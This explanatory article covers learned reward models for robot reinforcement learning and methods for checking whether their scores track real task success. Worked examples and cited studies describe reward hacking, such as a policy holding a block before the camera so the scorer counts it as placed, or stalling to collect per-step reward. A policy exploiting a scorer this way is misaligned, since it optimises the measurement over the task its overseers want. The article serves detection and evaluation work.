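# When language-model rewards diverge from environment return in reinforcement learning for control

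## Scores, rewards and environment return

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more frequent. In many of the field's successes, the reward came directly from the environment, such as a win at a board game, points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot had walked. Robotics researchers now often take the reward from another model instead, such as a language model, a vision-language model (which accepts both pictures and text) or a smaller network trained to recognise success. This works as long as the model's reward rises with the robot's actual performance at the task. Otherwise, training can increase the reward while the robot gets no better at the task, or gets worse. In motor control, the mismatch can also make training unstable.

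In a simple example, a robot arm stands at a table with a block and a bowl on it. A camera points at the scene, and the instruction is "put the block in the bowl".

### How the arm learns from reward

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. For the arm, the state includes the exact position of the block and the forces on the fingertips, while the observation may be only a camera image and the joint angles. At each step the arm performs an action, which here is a small motor command. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the block is in the bowl or time runs out.

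The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

Two returns are easy to confuse. The grounded return is the total by the environment's own measure, which is 1 if the block ends up in the bowl and 0 if it does not. The other return is the total the learning algorithm receives, which consists of a model's outputs when a model supplies the reward. A model that supplies rewards is called a scorer, its output is a score, and a score for progress during the episode is a process score.

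Policy-gradient methods learn directly from the return. The policy assigns probabilities to actions, the arm runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions from high-return episodes more probable. A successful episode gives credit to every action in it, including an irrelevant twitch before the grasp, and this misplaced credit cancels out only over many episodes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the resulting gradient estimates can have very high variance, which makes learning slow.

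Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from each state. The policy (the "actor") learns from the advantage, or how much better an action did than the critic predicted. Suppose the gripper is above the block and the critic predicts 0.4. If the episode ends with a return of 1, the advantage is about +0.6 and the action becomes more probable. If it ends with 0, the advantage is −0.4 and the action becomes less probable. The critic usually learns by moving each prediction toward the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. A reward at the end of an episode therefore gradually raises the predicted value of the states that lead to it.

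When a scorer supplies the reward, the critic learns to predict scores, and the advantage measures improvement in scores. The grounded return is not used in this procedure unless someone adds it.

### Why robotics uses learned scores

The obvious reward for the arm is 1 when the block is in the bowl and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never succeeds. If every episode in a batch returns 0, no action looks better than any other and the policy has nothing to learn from. Even an occasional success gives little information about the steps before it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a signal for final success cannot distinguish an action that advanced the task from one that did nothing or undid earlier progress.

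The traditional remedy is to write intermediate rewards by hand. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses a typical one for picking up an object. It penalises the distance between the gripper and the object, and adds a bonus for a grasp, which it detects when the gripper is commanded to close and the motor cannot reach the closed position. It adds a larger bonus when a grasp is registered and the gripper is more than 7 cm above the robot's base. This design is sensible, but neither bonus checks what the gripper is holding, so a jam on some other object would also count. Hand-written rewards tend to have flaws of this kind. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) says that real-robot projects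 usually have to choose between labelling episodes by hand and tuning brittle reward functions through long trial and error.

In a simulator, a reward function can read the block's coordinates from memory. On a real robot, the position must be estimated from sensor data, so the pick-up reward function above used colour segmentation and a depth camera to locate the object. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that an image can reveal an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction or contact state uncertain, and that a closed gripper does not prove a secure grasp.

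A learned scorer could avoid all of these problems by computing a numerical score from the camera images and the instruction.

### The families of scorer

One family of methods measures the similarity between a picture and a sentence, using networks such as CLIP, which learn from captioned images to turn pictures and texts into vectors that lie close together when they match. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the current frame with the text of the goal and the texts of other goals, converted the similarities into probabilities, and gave a reward of 1 whenever the goal's probability passed a threshold. Because the score depends on the alternatives, a picture of the block lying beside the bowl may well match "block in the bowl" better than "open the drawer" or "lift the cup", and the arm then gets the reward without the block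 being in the bowl.

A second approach shows a general vision-language model a picture or video and asks it for a rating or a yes-or-no answer. *TOPReward* (2026) gets a finer score by asking whether the robot has completed the task and using the probability that the model assigns to the answer "true". Nobody has to collect robot data for this. Zhang and colleagues regard scores from such untuned models as a rough prior about meaning, which usually needs normalising or thresholding before it can serve as a reward.

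Fine-tuned progress models get further training on robot videos. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to take the video of a whole episode with its instruction and return a grade from 1 to 5. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so they created failures by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot had not carried out and by cutting other videos short. *Large Reward Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much fine-tuning helps. In that experiment, robots learned by imitation, with a model's scores setting the weight of the recorded data. On a task called giraffe-in-bowl, plain imitation succeeded in 23 of 60 trials, weighting by an untuned model in 27, and weighting by the fine-tuned model in 34. On opening a drawer, the untuned model cut successes from 28 to 11, while the fine-tuned one raised them to 37. On pulling a tissue from a box, the untuned model did slightly better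 than the fine-tuned one, 57 to 53. The untuned model made results worse than plain imitation on two of the four tasks, and the fine-tuned model did so on none.

Verifiers are narrower, since they are classifiers trained on examples of success and failure, often for a single task. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate verifier for each of four assembly tasks. Each takes wrist-camera images and gives a reward of 1 when its output exceeds 0.85. This narrowness has advantages. Gao and colleagues report that HIL-SERL, a real-robot method that combines such a classifier with demonstrations and human corrections, raised mean success from 49.7% for imitation to 100%. The classifier does not account for all of that gain, because people intervened throughout. A verifier with a yes-or-no output also does not solve the problem of rare success, which is one reason these systems rely on demonstrations.

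The form of a reward model's output itself affects how well policies learn. In simulation, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same vision-language model to predict either success or progress and trained policies on its predictions. Policies trained on the progress grades learned nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward. Policies trained on the predicted success label did significantly worse.

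In the last family, the language model never observes the behaviour. It writes a reward function as code, which computes the reward from variables such as object positions. Eureka, one of the systems in Zhang and colleagues' survey, revises its code based on the results of policy training. The code is fast and people can read it, but it needs access to the state, so it is mainly useful in simulators. It can also reward the wrong behaviour if its conditions are incomplete. For example, a program that checks only the horizontal distance between block and bowl will reward an arm that holds the block above the bowl forever.

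### Motor commands and text commands

How well a language model can judge an action depends a good deal on what counts as an action. Some agents act through text commands. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent has at most 30 commands, such as "pick up mug 2", to finish a task. Each command describes its intended effect and the game replies in words, so a language model scoring a turn can read the whole history as text, a form it handles well.

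The arm's actions are lists of numbers. At twenty commands a second, for example, a ten-second attempt contains 200 commands, each moving the gripper a few millimetres. No single command means anything by itself, and two successive camera frames look almost the same. According to Zhang and colleagues, progress models tend to miss precise alignment, slight movement of an object, an unstable grasp and the first moments of a failed contact when they work from sparsely sampled frames or broad task stages. Low-level control consists largely of such details. Large models are also too slow to run at every control step, so the arm may execute many commands between scores.

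Scores are more reliable when actions are easy to interpret, but they can still diverge from task success. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained an ALFWorld agent on process scores from a learned model. Late in training, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its process score kept rising.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Because Baumli and colleagues worked in simulated environments, they could log the score and the true reward side by side. The two rose together with a systematic gap between them, and the true reward did not start to fall within their training budget. A gap therefore need not be disastrous in itself, and how it changes during training matters more.

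Suppose the arm has three behaviours. It can lower the block into the bowl, which works in 80% of attempts. It can drop the block from high above, which works in half of attempts. Or it can hold the block between the camera and the bowl, so that the block appears to be inside the bowl in the image. The invented numbers below show the average score per episode under three faulty scorers.

| Behaviour | Grounded return | Random noise | Constant offset | Wrong ordering |
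|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the block in | 0.80 | 0.80 (± 0.5 per episode) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Drops it from above | 0.50 | 0.50 (± 0.5 per episode) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Holds it before the camera | 0.00 | 0.00 (± 0.5 per episode) | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Random noise in the reward does not change which policy is best, provided the error averages zero for every behaviour. An error with a standard deviation of 0.5 per episode shrinks to 0.05 in the average of 100 episodes, small enough to tell 0.80 from 0.50. Running the extra episodes on a real arm takes hours of work and adds wear. But scorers' errors often do not average zero for every behaviour. A frozen network, read out without random sampling, gives the same picture the same number every time. If it overrates one view of the bowl, it will overrate that view in every episode, and averaging will not remove the error. Errors that look random across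 a mixed collection of videos can therefore consistently favour some behaviours during training.

A constant offset is harmless if it is the same for every episode. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that shifting the value of every policy by the same amount leaves their ordering unchanged. A critic will also eventually learn the offset and subtract it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless, since *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states that this never changes which policies are optimal.

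Many scorers give a score at every step, so a constant offset accumulates over the episode. In the tasks with a completion reward in *BEE* (2026), which include placing a bowl, success ends the episode, as is common. Suppose the scorer adds 0.1 at each step merely because a bowl is in view, and episodes last at most 100 steps. Without discounting, an arm that finishes at step 20 collects 3 points, 2 from the offset and 1 for success, while an arm that never finishes collects 10. The best policy under this score is therefore to delay finishing. If every episode ran for exactly 100 steps, the offset would add 10 points to every policy's total and wouldn't affect which policy is best.

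A wrong ordering changes the best policy whenever it ranks the wrong behaviour first. Under the scores in the last column of the table, the best policy holds the block in front of the camera, and a better learning algorithm or a longer run will only find that policy more reliably. Mistakes lower in the ranking are less serious because they leave the best policy unchanged, but they can still misdirect a partly trained policy. If the scorer swapped only the two worse behaviours, an arm that had found just those two so far would learn to favour the one that never works.

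The average error does not reliably show which of these cases applies. The scorer with the offset gives every behaviour the wrong score, while the one with the wrong ordering scores two of the three behaviours exactly right. Its error is on the third, holding the block up in front of the camera, which a person steering the arm to record demonstrations has no reason to do.

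## Comparing scores with outcomes on recorded episodes

Testers can find some of a scorer's errors before any robot trains on it. The easiest way is to take recorded episodes, establish whether the block ended up in the bowl in each one, run the scorer on the recordings, and compare its scores with the outcomes. The result depends heavily on which episodes the tester includes and which statistic they compute, and a useless scorer can get a perfect result on one commonly used statistic.

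### Error and correlation

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the score and the truth:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |sᵢ − gᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the score of episode i, gᵢ is its grounded return and N is the number of episodes. For process scores, an annotated percentage of progress replaces gᵢ. The size of the error matters if someone plans to threshold the score or add it to another reward, but a small error does not mean that better episodes get higher scores. On recordings of demonstrations alone, the scorer with the wrong ordering in the previous section would have an MAE of zero. MAE is even less useful when success is rare. If 1% of episodes succeed, a scorer that always outputs 0 has an MAE of 0.01.

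Real scorers show the same split between error and ordering. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares several on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. One is Robometer, a progress model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues presented in *ROBOMETER* (2026). Its mean squared error was 0.21, against 0.64 for TOPReward. The comparison also includes Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in order:

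τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ordering gives a τ of 1, and random scores give about 0. TOPReward's τ was about 0.2. Robometer's was 0.03, so its ordering was barely better than random, even though its error was a third of TOPReward's.

Correlation with return avoids part of this problem. The usual (Pearson) correlation is the covariance of score and return divided by the product of their standard deviations. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change it. The correlation can still be badly misleading when the recordings come from several policies.

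Imagine 100 episodes from a well-trained policy that succeeds 90% of the time and 100 from an early policy that succeeds 10% of the time. The trained policy moves smoothly and the early one jerks about. A scorer responds only to smoothness: it gives 0.8 to smooth episodes and 0.2 to jerky ones, plus some noise (standard deviation 0.1) that has nothing to do with the outcome. Over all 200 episodes, the correlation between score and success is about 0.76, which looks respectable. Within either policy it is zero. The covariance splits into two parts:

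cov(s, g) = average covariance within each policy + covariance between the policies' averages

In this example, the scores agree with the outcomes only when both are averaged over each policy's episodes. A policy-gradient algorithm can't use this agreement, because it compares the current policy's episodes with one another. Every episode of the trained policy looks smooth, so the scores contain no information about which ones put the block in the bowl.

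The correlation within one policy can also be low because the outcomes of its episodes vary little. For example, if a scorer outputs the true return plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its correlation with success is 0.71 when half of the episodes succeed and 0.20 when 1% do, although its errors are the same size in both cases.

### A clock gets a perfect result

The grounded return arrives at the end of an episode, so process scores need some other reference. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, proposed value-order correlation (VOC). An expert demonstration moves steadily towards the goal, so a good progress score should rise from frame to frame. VOC is the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. For n frames without tied scores it is

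VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dₜ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dₜ is the difference between frame t's place in the video and the rank of its score. The result lies between −1 and 1.

A scorer that ignores the picture and outputs t/n, the fraction of the video that has elapsed, gets a VOC of exactly 1, because every frame's rank equals its place and every dₜ is zero. It gets the same VOC on a video of the arm waving over an empty table. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) included such a scorer as a baseline in its benchmark of 35 two-armed tasks. The scorer got a perfect VOC but ranked successful episodes above failed ones only 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

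Language models can behave much like this clock. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model they mainly used, the frames in chronological order, it produced steadily rising values whatever the robot did, so VOC was about equally high for successes and failures. Their method, GVL, shuffles all the frames after the first, so the model has to judge progress from the content of each frame. This makes a high VOC much more informative, but shuffling requires a finished video. Ma and colleagues also note that VOC suits tasks whose frames have a single natural order, which excludes wiping and stirring.

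VOC and outcome are only loosely connected in Liu and colleagues' results. The table shows six of their scorers with no training on the benchmark's tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general model from OpenAI, and Flora and RynnValue are fine-tuned on robot data.

| Scorer | VOC | Successes scored above failures |
|---|---|---|
| Time counter | 1.00 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 90% |
| Flora | 0.94 | 90% |
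| TOPReward (32B) | 0.94 | 60% |
| Robometer (4B) | 0.86 | 81% |
| RynnValue (4B) | 0.73 | 82% |

Flora and TOPReward have the same VOC to two decimals but differ by 30 points in the more important column. Liang and colleagues found the same gap while building Robometer. They trained one version on progress labels alone, a second that also used comparisons between episodes, and a third that added failed episodes. VOC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, while τ rose from 0.31 to 0.54 to 0.64. (They computed VOC with the Pearson correlation rather than ranks.) On a separate dataset of robot failures, choosing by VOC would have meant picking the wrong model. A general vision-language model fine-tuned on that dataset had a VOC of 0.73 and a τ of 0.10, while Robometer without fine-tuning had a VOC of 0.65 and a τ of 0.44.

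A low VOC on clean expert videos is still informative because it usually means the score is too noisy or too flat to guide the arm through the task, but a high VOC is only weak evidence that the score tracks progress. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that benchmarks containing only successful, steadily advancing episodes cannot separate progress from elapsed time. *ViVa* (2026), which covers shirt folding, box packaging and paper organisation, warns that a higher overall correlation need not mean better values, and checks for drops in the score at frames where people had marked an error.

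### Ranking successes above failures

The table's last column gives pairwise ordering accuracy. Among all pairs of one successful and one failed episode of the same task, this is the percentage in which the success has the higher score. Random scores give 50%. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy as a fraction, so a τ of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

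It is better to report ties separately from pairs ranked in the wrong order, because a tie gives the policy no information while a wrong ranking gives it wrong information. Liu and colleagues count ties as errors, so a scorer that always outputs 0.5 gets 0%. The reward models of Lee and colleagues got 28% and 31%, which is lower than guessing would get, but they give grades from 1 to 5 and therefore tie often.

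Ordering accuracy is the most useful single number because learning depends on which episodes score higher than others. But it can be high despite serious errors among the highest scores. Suppose 100 episodes include 10 successes that score 0.80, 85 failures that score 0.10 and 5 failures that score 0.95. Of the 900 success-failure pairs, 850 are in the right order, an accuracy of 94%. Yet the five highest-scoring episodes are all failures, and training will push the policy hardest towards them.

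The accuracy also depends on the kinds of failure in the recordings. In *RoboValue*, people steered the robots with virtual-reality controllers and staged the failures. In one task, a pen slips from the gripper and the robot continues the insertion with nothing in its grip. This mistake is realistic, but a half-trained policy makes many others that no person would think of staging. GPT-6.1 Sol's 90% accuracy therefore probably overstates how well it would score episodes in reinforcement learning.

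### Human rankings on RoboArena

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, used failures from real policies. The recordings come from RoboArena, a shared testing scheme for robot policies. An evaluator chooses a task, runs several policies on the same robot from similar starting positions without knowing which policy is which, and scores each attempt from 0 (failure) to 100 (success).

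The authors used these marks to rank attempts within each task, keeping every pair of attempts with different marks. They summed the reward model's outputs over all steps of each attempt and counted how often the attempt with the higher human mark also had the higher total. They then combined the results across tasks, weighting each task by its number of pairs.

They tested three reward models. ReWind learns from expert videos and from artificial failures made by altering those videos. GVL was run with GPT-5, and Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. On picking and placing, which includes "put the block in the bowl", the models' rankings matched the human order on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s on reorienting objects and pouring. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52% to 62%, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

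Some individual episodes are more worrying than the averages. In a video from the authors' laboratory, the robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another episode, the robot spilled some nuts while pouring them from a cup onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising through the spill. The robot did move towards the goal in both cases, and VOC would have counted the rising scores in the models' favour.

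This is a harder test than separating success from failure, because the evaluator may have given two successful attempts different marks for neatness or safety. Someone who cares only whether the block is in the bowl might see better agreement. Adding up the outputs also favours long episodes, as with the constant offset in the previous section, so part of the disagreement may come from the addition rather than the model. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and newer models have overtaken it. Still, even at 77% on the easiest category, roughly one comparison in four is wrong. The authors attribute this mainly to a shortage of failed episodes in the training data, and GVL's rankings improved when they added videos of robot failures to its prompt.

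### Precision when success is rare

Recall and precision describe a verifier that passes or fails whole episodes. Recall is the share of successful episodes that pass. Precision is the share of passed episodes that were successful. Precision matters because a policy learns from the episodes that pass, but it also depends on how often the policy succeeds.

Take a verifier that passes 90% of successes and 5% of failures. If p is the policy's success rate,

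precision = 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

Out of 10,000 episodes, this gives:

| Success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The verifier is the same in every row. Its precision is 95% on a balanced set of recordings, but at the start of training, when the policy succeeds in 1% of episodes, it rewards more than five failures for every success it rewards. To keep 95% precision at that success rate, it could pass only about one failure in 2,100. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 6,300 recorded failures with no false positives, because when none of n failures passes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n.

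Training can still succeed when the reward has low precision. If the false positives fall evenly over all kinds of failure, each failure earns a reward 5% of the time and each success 90% of the time, so the average reward still favours success, as it does under random noise. But suppose all the false positives come from one behaviour. If one failure in twenty is the arm holding the block in front of the camera, and that view always passes, that behaviour earns a reward 100% of the time, more often than putting the block in the bowl. The overall false-positive rate is 5% in both cases, so the tester has to break it down by type of failure.

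Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Low recall is harmful because it leaves many successes unrewarded, and a policy that rarely succeeds has few to learn from.

### Reward models on LIBERO

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, ran an unusually large check of this kind. They had about 10,000 recorded episodes for each of four suites of LIBERO tasks, with the true outcomes from the simulator. They compared Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with no robot-specific training, with Robometer, whose training data included LIBERO. Qwen3-VL received the video and a short prompt and answered five times, and the episode passed if at least four answers were "success". For Robometer, an episode passed if the predicted probability of success went above 0.85.

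| Suite | Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Object | Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Goal | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% |
| Goal | Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% |

On the other two suites, which vary the arrangement of objects and the length of the task, Qwen3-VL also did well, but Robometer did noticeably worse than on Object. The authors do not explain why. Neither scorer was fit for use on the Goal suite, where Robometer missed more than nine in ten successes and most of the episodes it passed were failures. This is the most important result, and a single average over LIBERO would have hidden it.

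The Object figures need the base-rate correction before anyone relies on them for a new policy. If half of those episodes were successes, a precision of 90.6% implies that Qwen3-VL labeled about 9.5% of failures as successes. At that error rate, Qwen3-VL's precision would be about 9% for a policy that succeeds 1% of the time.

The comparison is also between two complete set-ups, each with its own threshold, and a lower threshold would have raised Robometer's recall. Wang and colleagues also found that longer prompts with robot-specific criteria made Qwen3-VL too strict and reduced its recall. Robometer was close to perfect on the Object suite in this comparison, but *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* reports a τ of only 0.09 for the same model on the same suite. Robometer has separate outputs for progress and success, and Wang and colleagues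 used the success output. The other paper may have used the progress output or a different set of episodes, which could explain the contradiction.

### How to run the check

A sensible version for the arm and the bowl would go like this.

1. Record episodes from the policy that is about to be trained, and from a few earlier and later checkpoints if they exist. Keep a random sample from each, so that the success rates are real. Then add failures on purpose: the block beside the bowl, the block held above it, the bowl tipped over, the block in front of the camera. Where possible, match successes and failures that begin from the same position, as *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) does, so that the scene itself gives nothing away.

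2. Establish the outcomes without the scorer, by simulator state, a sensor in the bowl or a person, and do it before looking at any scores. Note the type of each failure.

3. Fix the scorer's prompt, camera, frame rate and threshold, and compute each episode's total exactly as the training code will. A change to any of these makes a different scorer, which needs a new test.

4. Compute ordering accuracy separately for each task and each policy, with ties listed apart. Look at the highest-scoring failures by eye. If the current policy has no successes, start some episodes with the block already in the gripper. Expert demonstrations are a poor substitute, because the scorer may recognise the expert's smooth motion instead of the outcome.

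5. Compute recall, and the false-positive rate for each type of failure. Work out precision from these for the success rates that training will pass through, including the lowest. Give the uncertainty as well: if 5 of 100 failures pass, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

6. For a process score, compute VOC on clean successes only, with a time counter beside it. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) keeps successes with retries and failures out of its VOC for this reason, since a good score should fall when the robot drops something, and includes them when it tests whether the score predicts the outcome. Report MAE only if the size of the score will matter in training.

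7. Choose the threshold on some tasks and test it on others. If the scorer is fine-tuned, keep whole tasks out of its training data too. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) has 29,500 annotated episodes of 50 tasks and sensibly reports MAE together with measures of how well the scores separate success from failure, but it divides the data by episode. Its test therefore measures performance on new attempts at familiar tasks, and an arm with a new instruction needs the harder test. Report the worst task as well as the average.

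8. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on fresh episodes as the policy changes, because a policy that has learned to lift the block will fail in ways that the first recordings do not contain.

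## Testing whether the score follows the task's meaning

A tester can check whether the score follows the task's meaning by changing either the video or its instruction in a way that has a known effect on the correct score, then running the scorer again. For example, if a video shows a robot arm putting the block in the bowl, the score should be high for "put the block in the bowl" and low for "put the sponge in the bowl". This check needs far fewer labels than comparing scores with outcomes, which requires many episodes with known outcomes and covers only recorded failures.

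A tester needs some changes that should lower the score and some that should leave it the same, because a scorer can pass either kind of test without following the task's meaning. It could pass the first kind by giving a low score to any unusual sentence, and the second by always outputting 0.5.

### Seven changes

Negating the instruction, as in "do not put the block in the bowl", should turn a success into a failure. If the score stays high, it depends on the words "block" and "bowl" but not on the negation. Few people would give a robot this instruction, but real instructions often contain a smaller negation, such as "without touching the rim".

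Changing the object named in the instruction, for example to a sponge, shows whether the score depends on the object or only on the type of action. The sponge has to be on the table too. Otherwise the scorer can pass the test just because there is no sponge in the image.

In a reversed video, the block leaves the bowl and ends up on the table. If this video gets a high score, the score depends on what appears in the frames, not on the direction of change. If a progress score rises during the reversed video, it is probably tracking elapsed time. The test doesn't suit stirring, which looks much the same in both directions. A block that flies upwards may also get a low score only because it looks strange. Drawers work better, because a reversed video of a drawer opening should get a high score for "close the drawer".

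Cutting the episode just before the gripper opens shows whether a half-finished task earns credit. It also detects the time counter from the previous section, because that counter's output reaches 1 at the end of any clip, no matter how early the tester cuts it.

Reordering subtasks requires an instruction with at least two steps, such as "put the block in the bowl, then push the bowl to the wall". This test detects a score that depends on which steps happened but not on their order. Swapping the steps in the text is better than swapping them in the video, because swapping the halves of a video leaves a visible jump where they join.

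A score that depends on the video alone, for example on smooth motion, won't change when the video is paired with an instruction from another task, such as "open the drawer". This test needs no outcome labels, because no drawer opens in the video whether or not the block reaches the bowl.

Paraphrasing the instruction should leave the score unchanged. If the score moves, it depends on the wording. This test needs no outcome labels either.

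### Shared words and half-finished tasks

Scorers that measure the similarity between pictures and text are especially likely to fail these tests. They usually compute the cosine of the angle between two vectors, v for the video and u for the instruction:

score = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, describe two faults of this measure. The first, which they call state entanglement, occurs when behaviour gets a high score because its description resembles the instruction, although it leads to a different state. Their example is the pair "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill".

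A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every word except "the" has its own axis, and a sentence's vector has a 1 for each word it contains. The two pill sentences share two of their three words, so their cosine is about 0.67. "Put the block in the bowl" and "put the block beside the bowl" share three of four words, which gives 0.75. A video whose vector matches the second sentence would therefore score 0.75 for the first. Real networks do not count words, but they can also give overlapping descriptions similar vectors.

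The second fault is composition insensitivity, where the score gives too much credit to incomplete tasks or to steps done in the wrong order. Suppose a task has two steps, represented by perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and the instruction's vector is a + b. A video of only the first step has the vector a and scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, although the task is only half done. A video of both steps in the wrong order has the vector b + a, which equals a + b, so it gets a perfect score of 1.

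Real encoders do more than add up the steps, and some process frames in sequence. But Huang and colleagues say the compact vectors these encoders produce still carry little information about order. In their experiments with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to collect rewards for easy parts of an instruction, such as moving in some direction, and to skip actions that required good timing.

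### Altered videos and instructions in three games

Huang and colleagues checked for both faults by altering matched pairs of videos and instructions. They used Montezuma's Revenge, a survival game called Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which the agent must visit objects in a given order. Of their two reward models, Pixl2R compares only the latest frame with the instruction, while ELLM- uses a stretch of recent behaviour. Both rely on CLIP or a similar encoder, which the team fine-tuned on expert play using 80,000 training pairs for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

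They made four kinds of change:

- They reversed the order of the frames.
- They negated the instruction by adding "do not" or "avoid".
- They joined two videos and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the videos or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs, then left out one of the videos or one of the instructions.

The altered pairs still got high scores in all three games, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as negative examples. One of the changes is debatable, because an agent that does two tasks when the instruction names only the first has arguably still followed the instruction. Some failures come from the input rather than the cosine. Pixl2R has only the latest frame, so it cannot detect the order of two steps unless the order leaves a visible trace. This limitation doesn't apply to ELLM-, which has the earlier frames.

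A check against recorded outcomes would have made ELLM- look accurate, since it had 98% precision and 97% recall on the Crafter test pairs. Yet agents trained with its rewards got a game score of 10.8, while the same learning algorithm without them got 16.8. The scorer may not be the only cause, since Huang and colleagues also found that a fixed list of instructions hindered Crafter agents. For example, the list had no advice on what to do when a zombie attacks.

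### Newer scorers and the wrong object

Those experiments covered only encoders that turn the video and the text into separate vectors. Newer scorers are mostly generative models that process the video and the instruction together, and the scores from the best of them change clearly when the instruction is replaced with a completely different one. *TOPReward*, which uses the probability that a model assigns to "true" as its score, tested this by scoring videos from 20 tasks under all 20 instructions. It then rescaled the grid of scores so that every row and column summed to 1. On average, the correct instruction received 0.42 of the total with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.15 with Robometer, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

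The gap between the two scorers depends partly on the method used to convert their outputs to positive weights, so counting how often the correct instruction ranked first would have been a cleaner comparison. The average log-probability of "true" is easier to interpret. Over 150 successful videos, it was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, corresponding to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%.

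The wording of the question matters. *TOPReward* also tested scoring the probability of the whole instruction given the video, and this worked less well. The paper suggests that the model may give credit for objects that are merely visible. If the video shows an apple, the word "apple" in "peel the apple" becomes more probable even if nobody peels it.

Similar objects are a much harder test than unrelated instructions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the robot had failed by opening the upper drawer instead.

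They then changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. This reversed the correct ranking, but Robometer still gave higher scores to the episodes in which the middle drawer opened. Its score depended on the type of task and not on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B, one of the models from Lee and colleagues, similarly gave an average score of 0.95 both to successes and to episodes with the wrong drawer. Training on either model's scores made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

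Luo and colleagues tried to cancel the error by scoring each episode with Robometer under both instructions and subtracting one score from the other. The difference ranked the wrong drawer above the right one.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. When the other cube on the table was nearly the same red, Robometer's score was higher for one starting position, whichever cube the robot stacked. The score depended more on which cube the robot stacked when the other cube was blue. An object-swap test with a blue cube could therefore miss an error that appears with a similar red one.

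Reward models can give high scores when the robot moves the wrong object, even if it looks quite different from the right one. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a video in which a robot was supposed to put an onion into a pot but instead placed an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. RoboReward-4B gave this a 4 out of 5, while RoboReward-8B and two general models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, gave it a 5. This is a single example, and the paper uses it to showcase its own model, which correctly gave it a 1.

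RoboReward's mistakes are informative because Lee and colleagues trained it on mismatched instructions and shortened videos. This training covered two of the seven tests, so good results on those would be weak evidence of how well it handles other changes.

RoboReward's prompt, which *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces, has the model "judge only the final state", so the score can miss steps done in the wrong order. It can catch the mistake when the wrong order changes the final state. For example, if the arm puts the lid on the bowl too early, the block ends up on top of the lid. But if the instruction is to wipe the bowl and then put the block in it, the final state may look the same in either order, so this kind of task needs a separate score for each step.

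### Paraphrases

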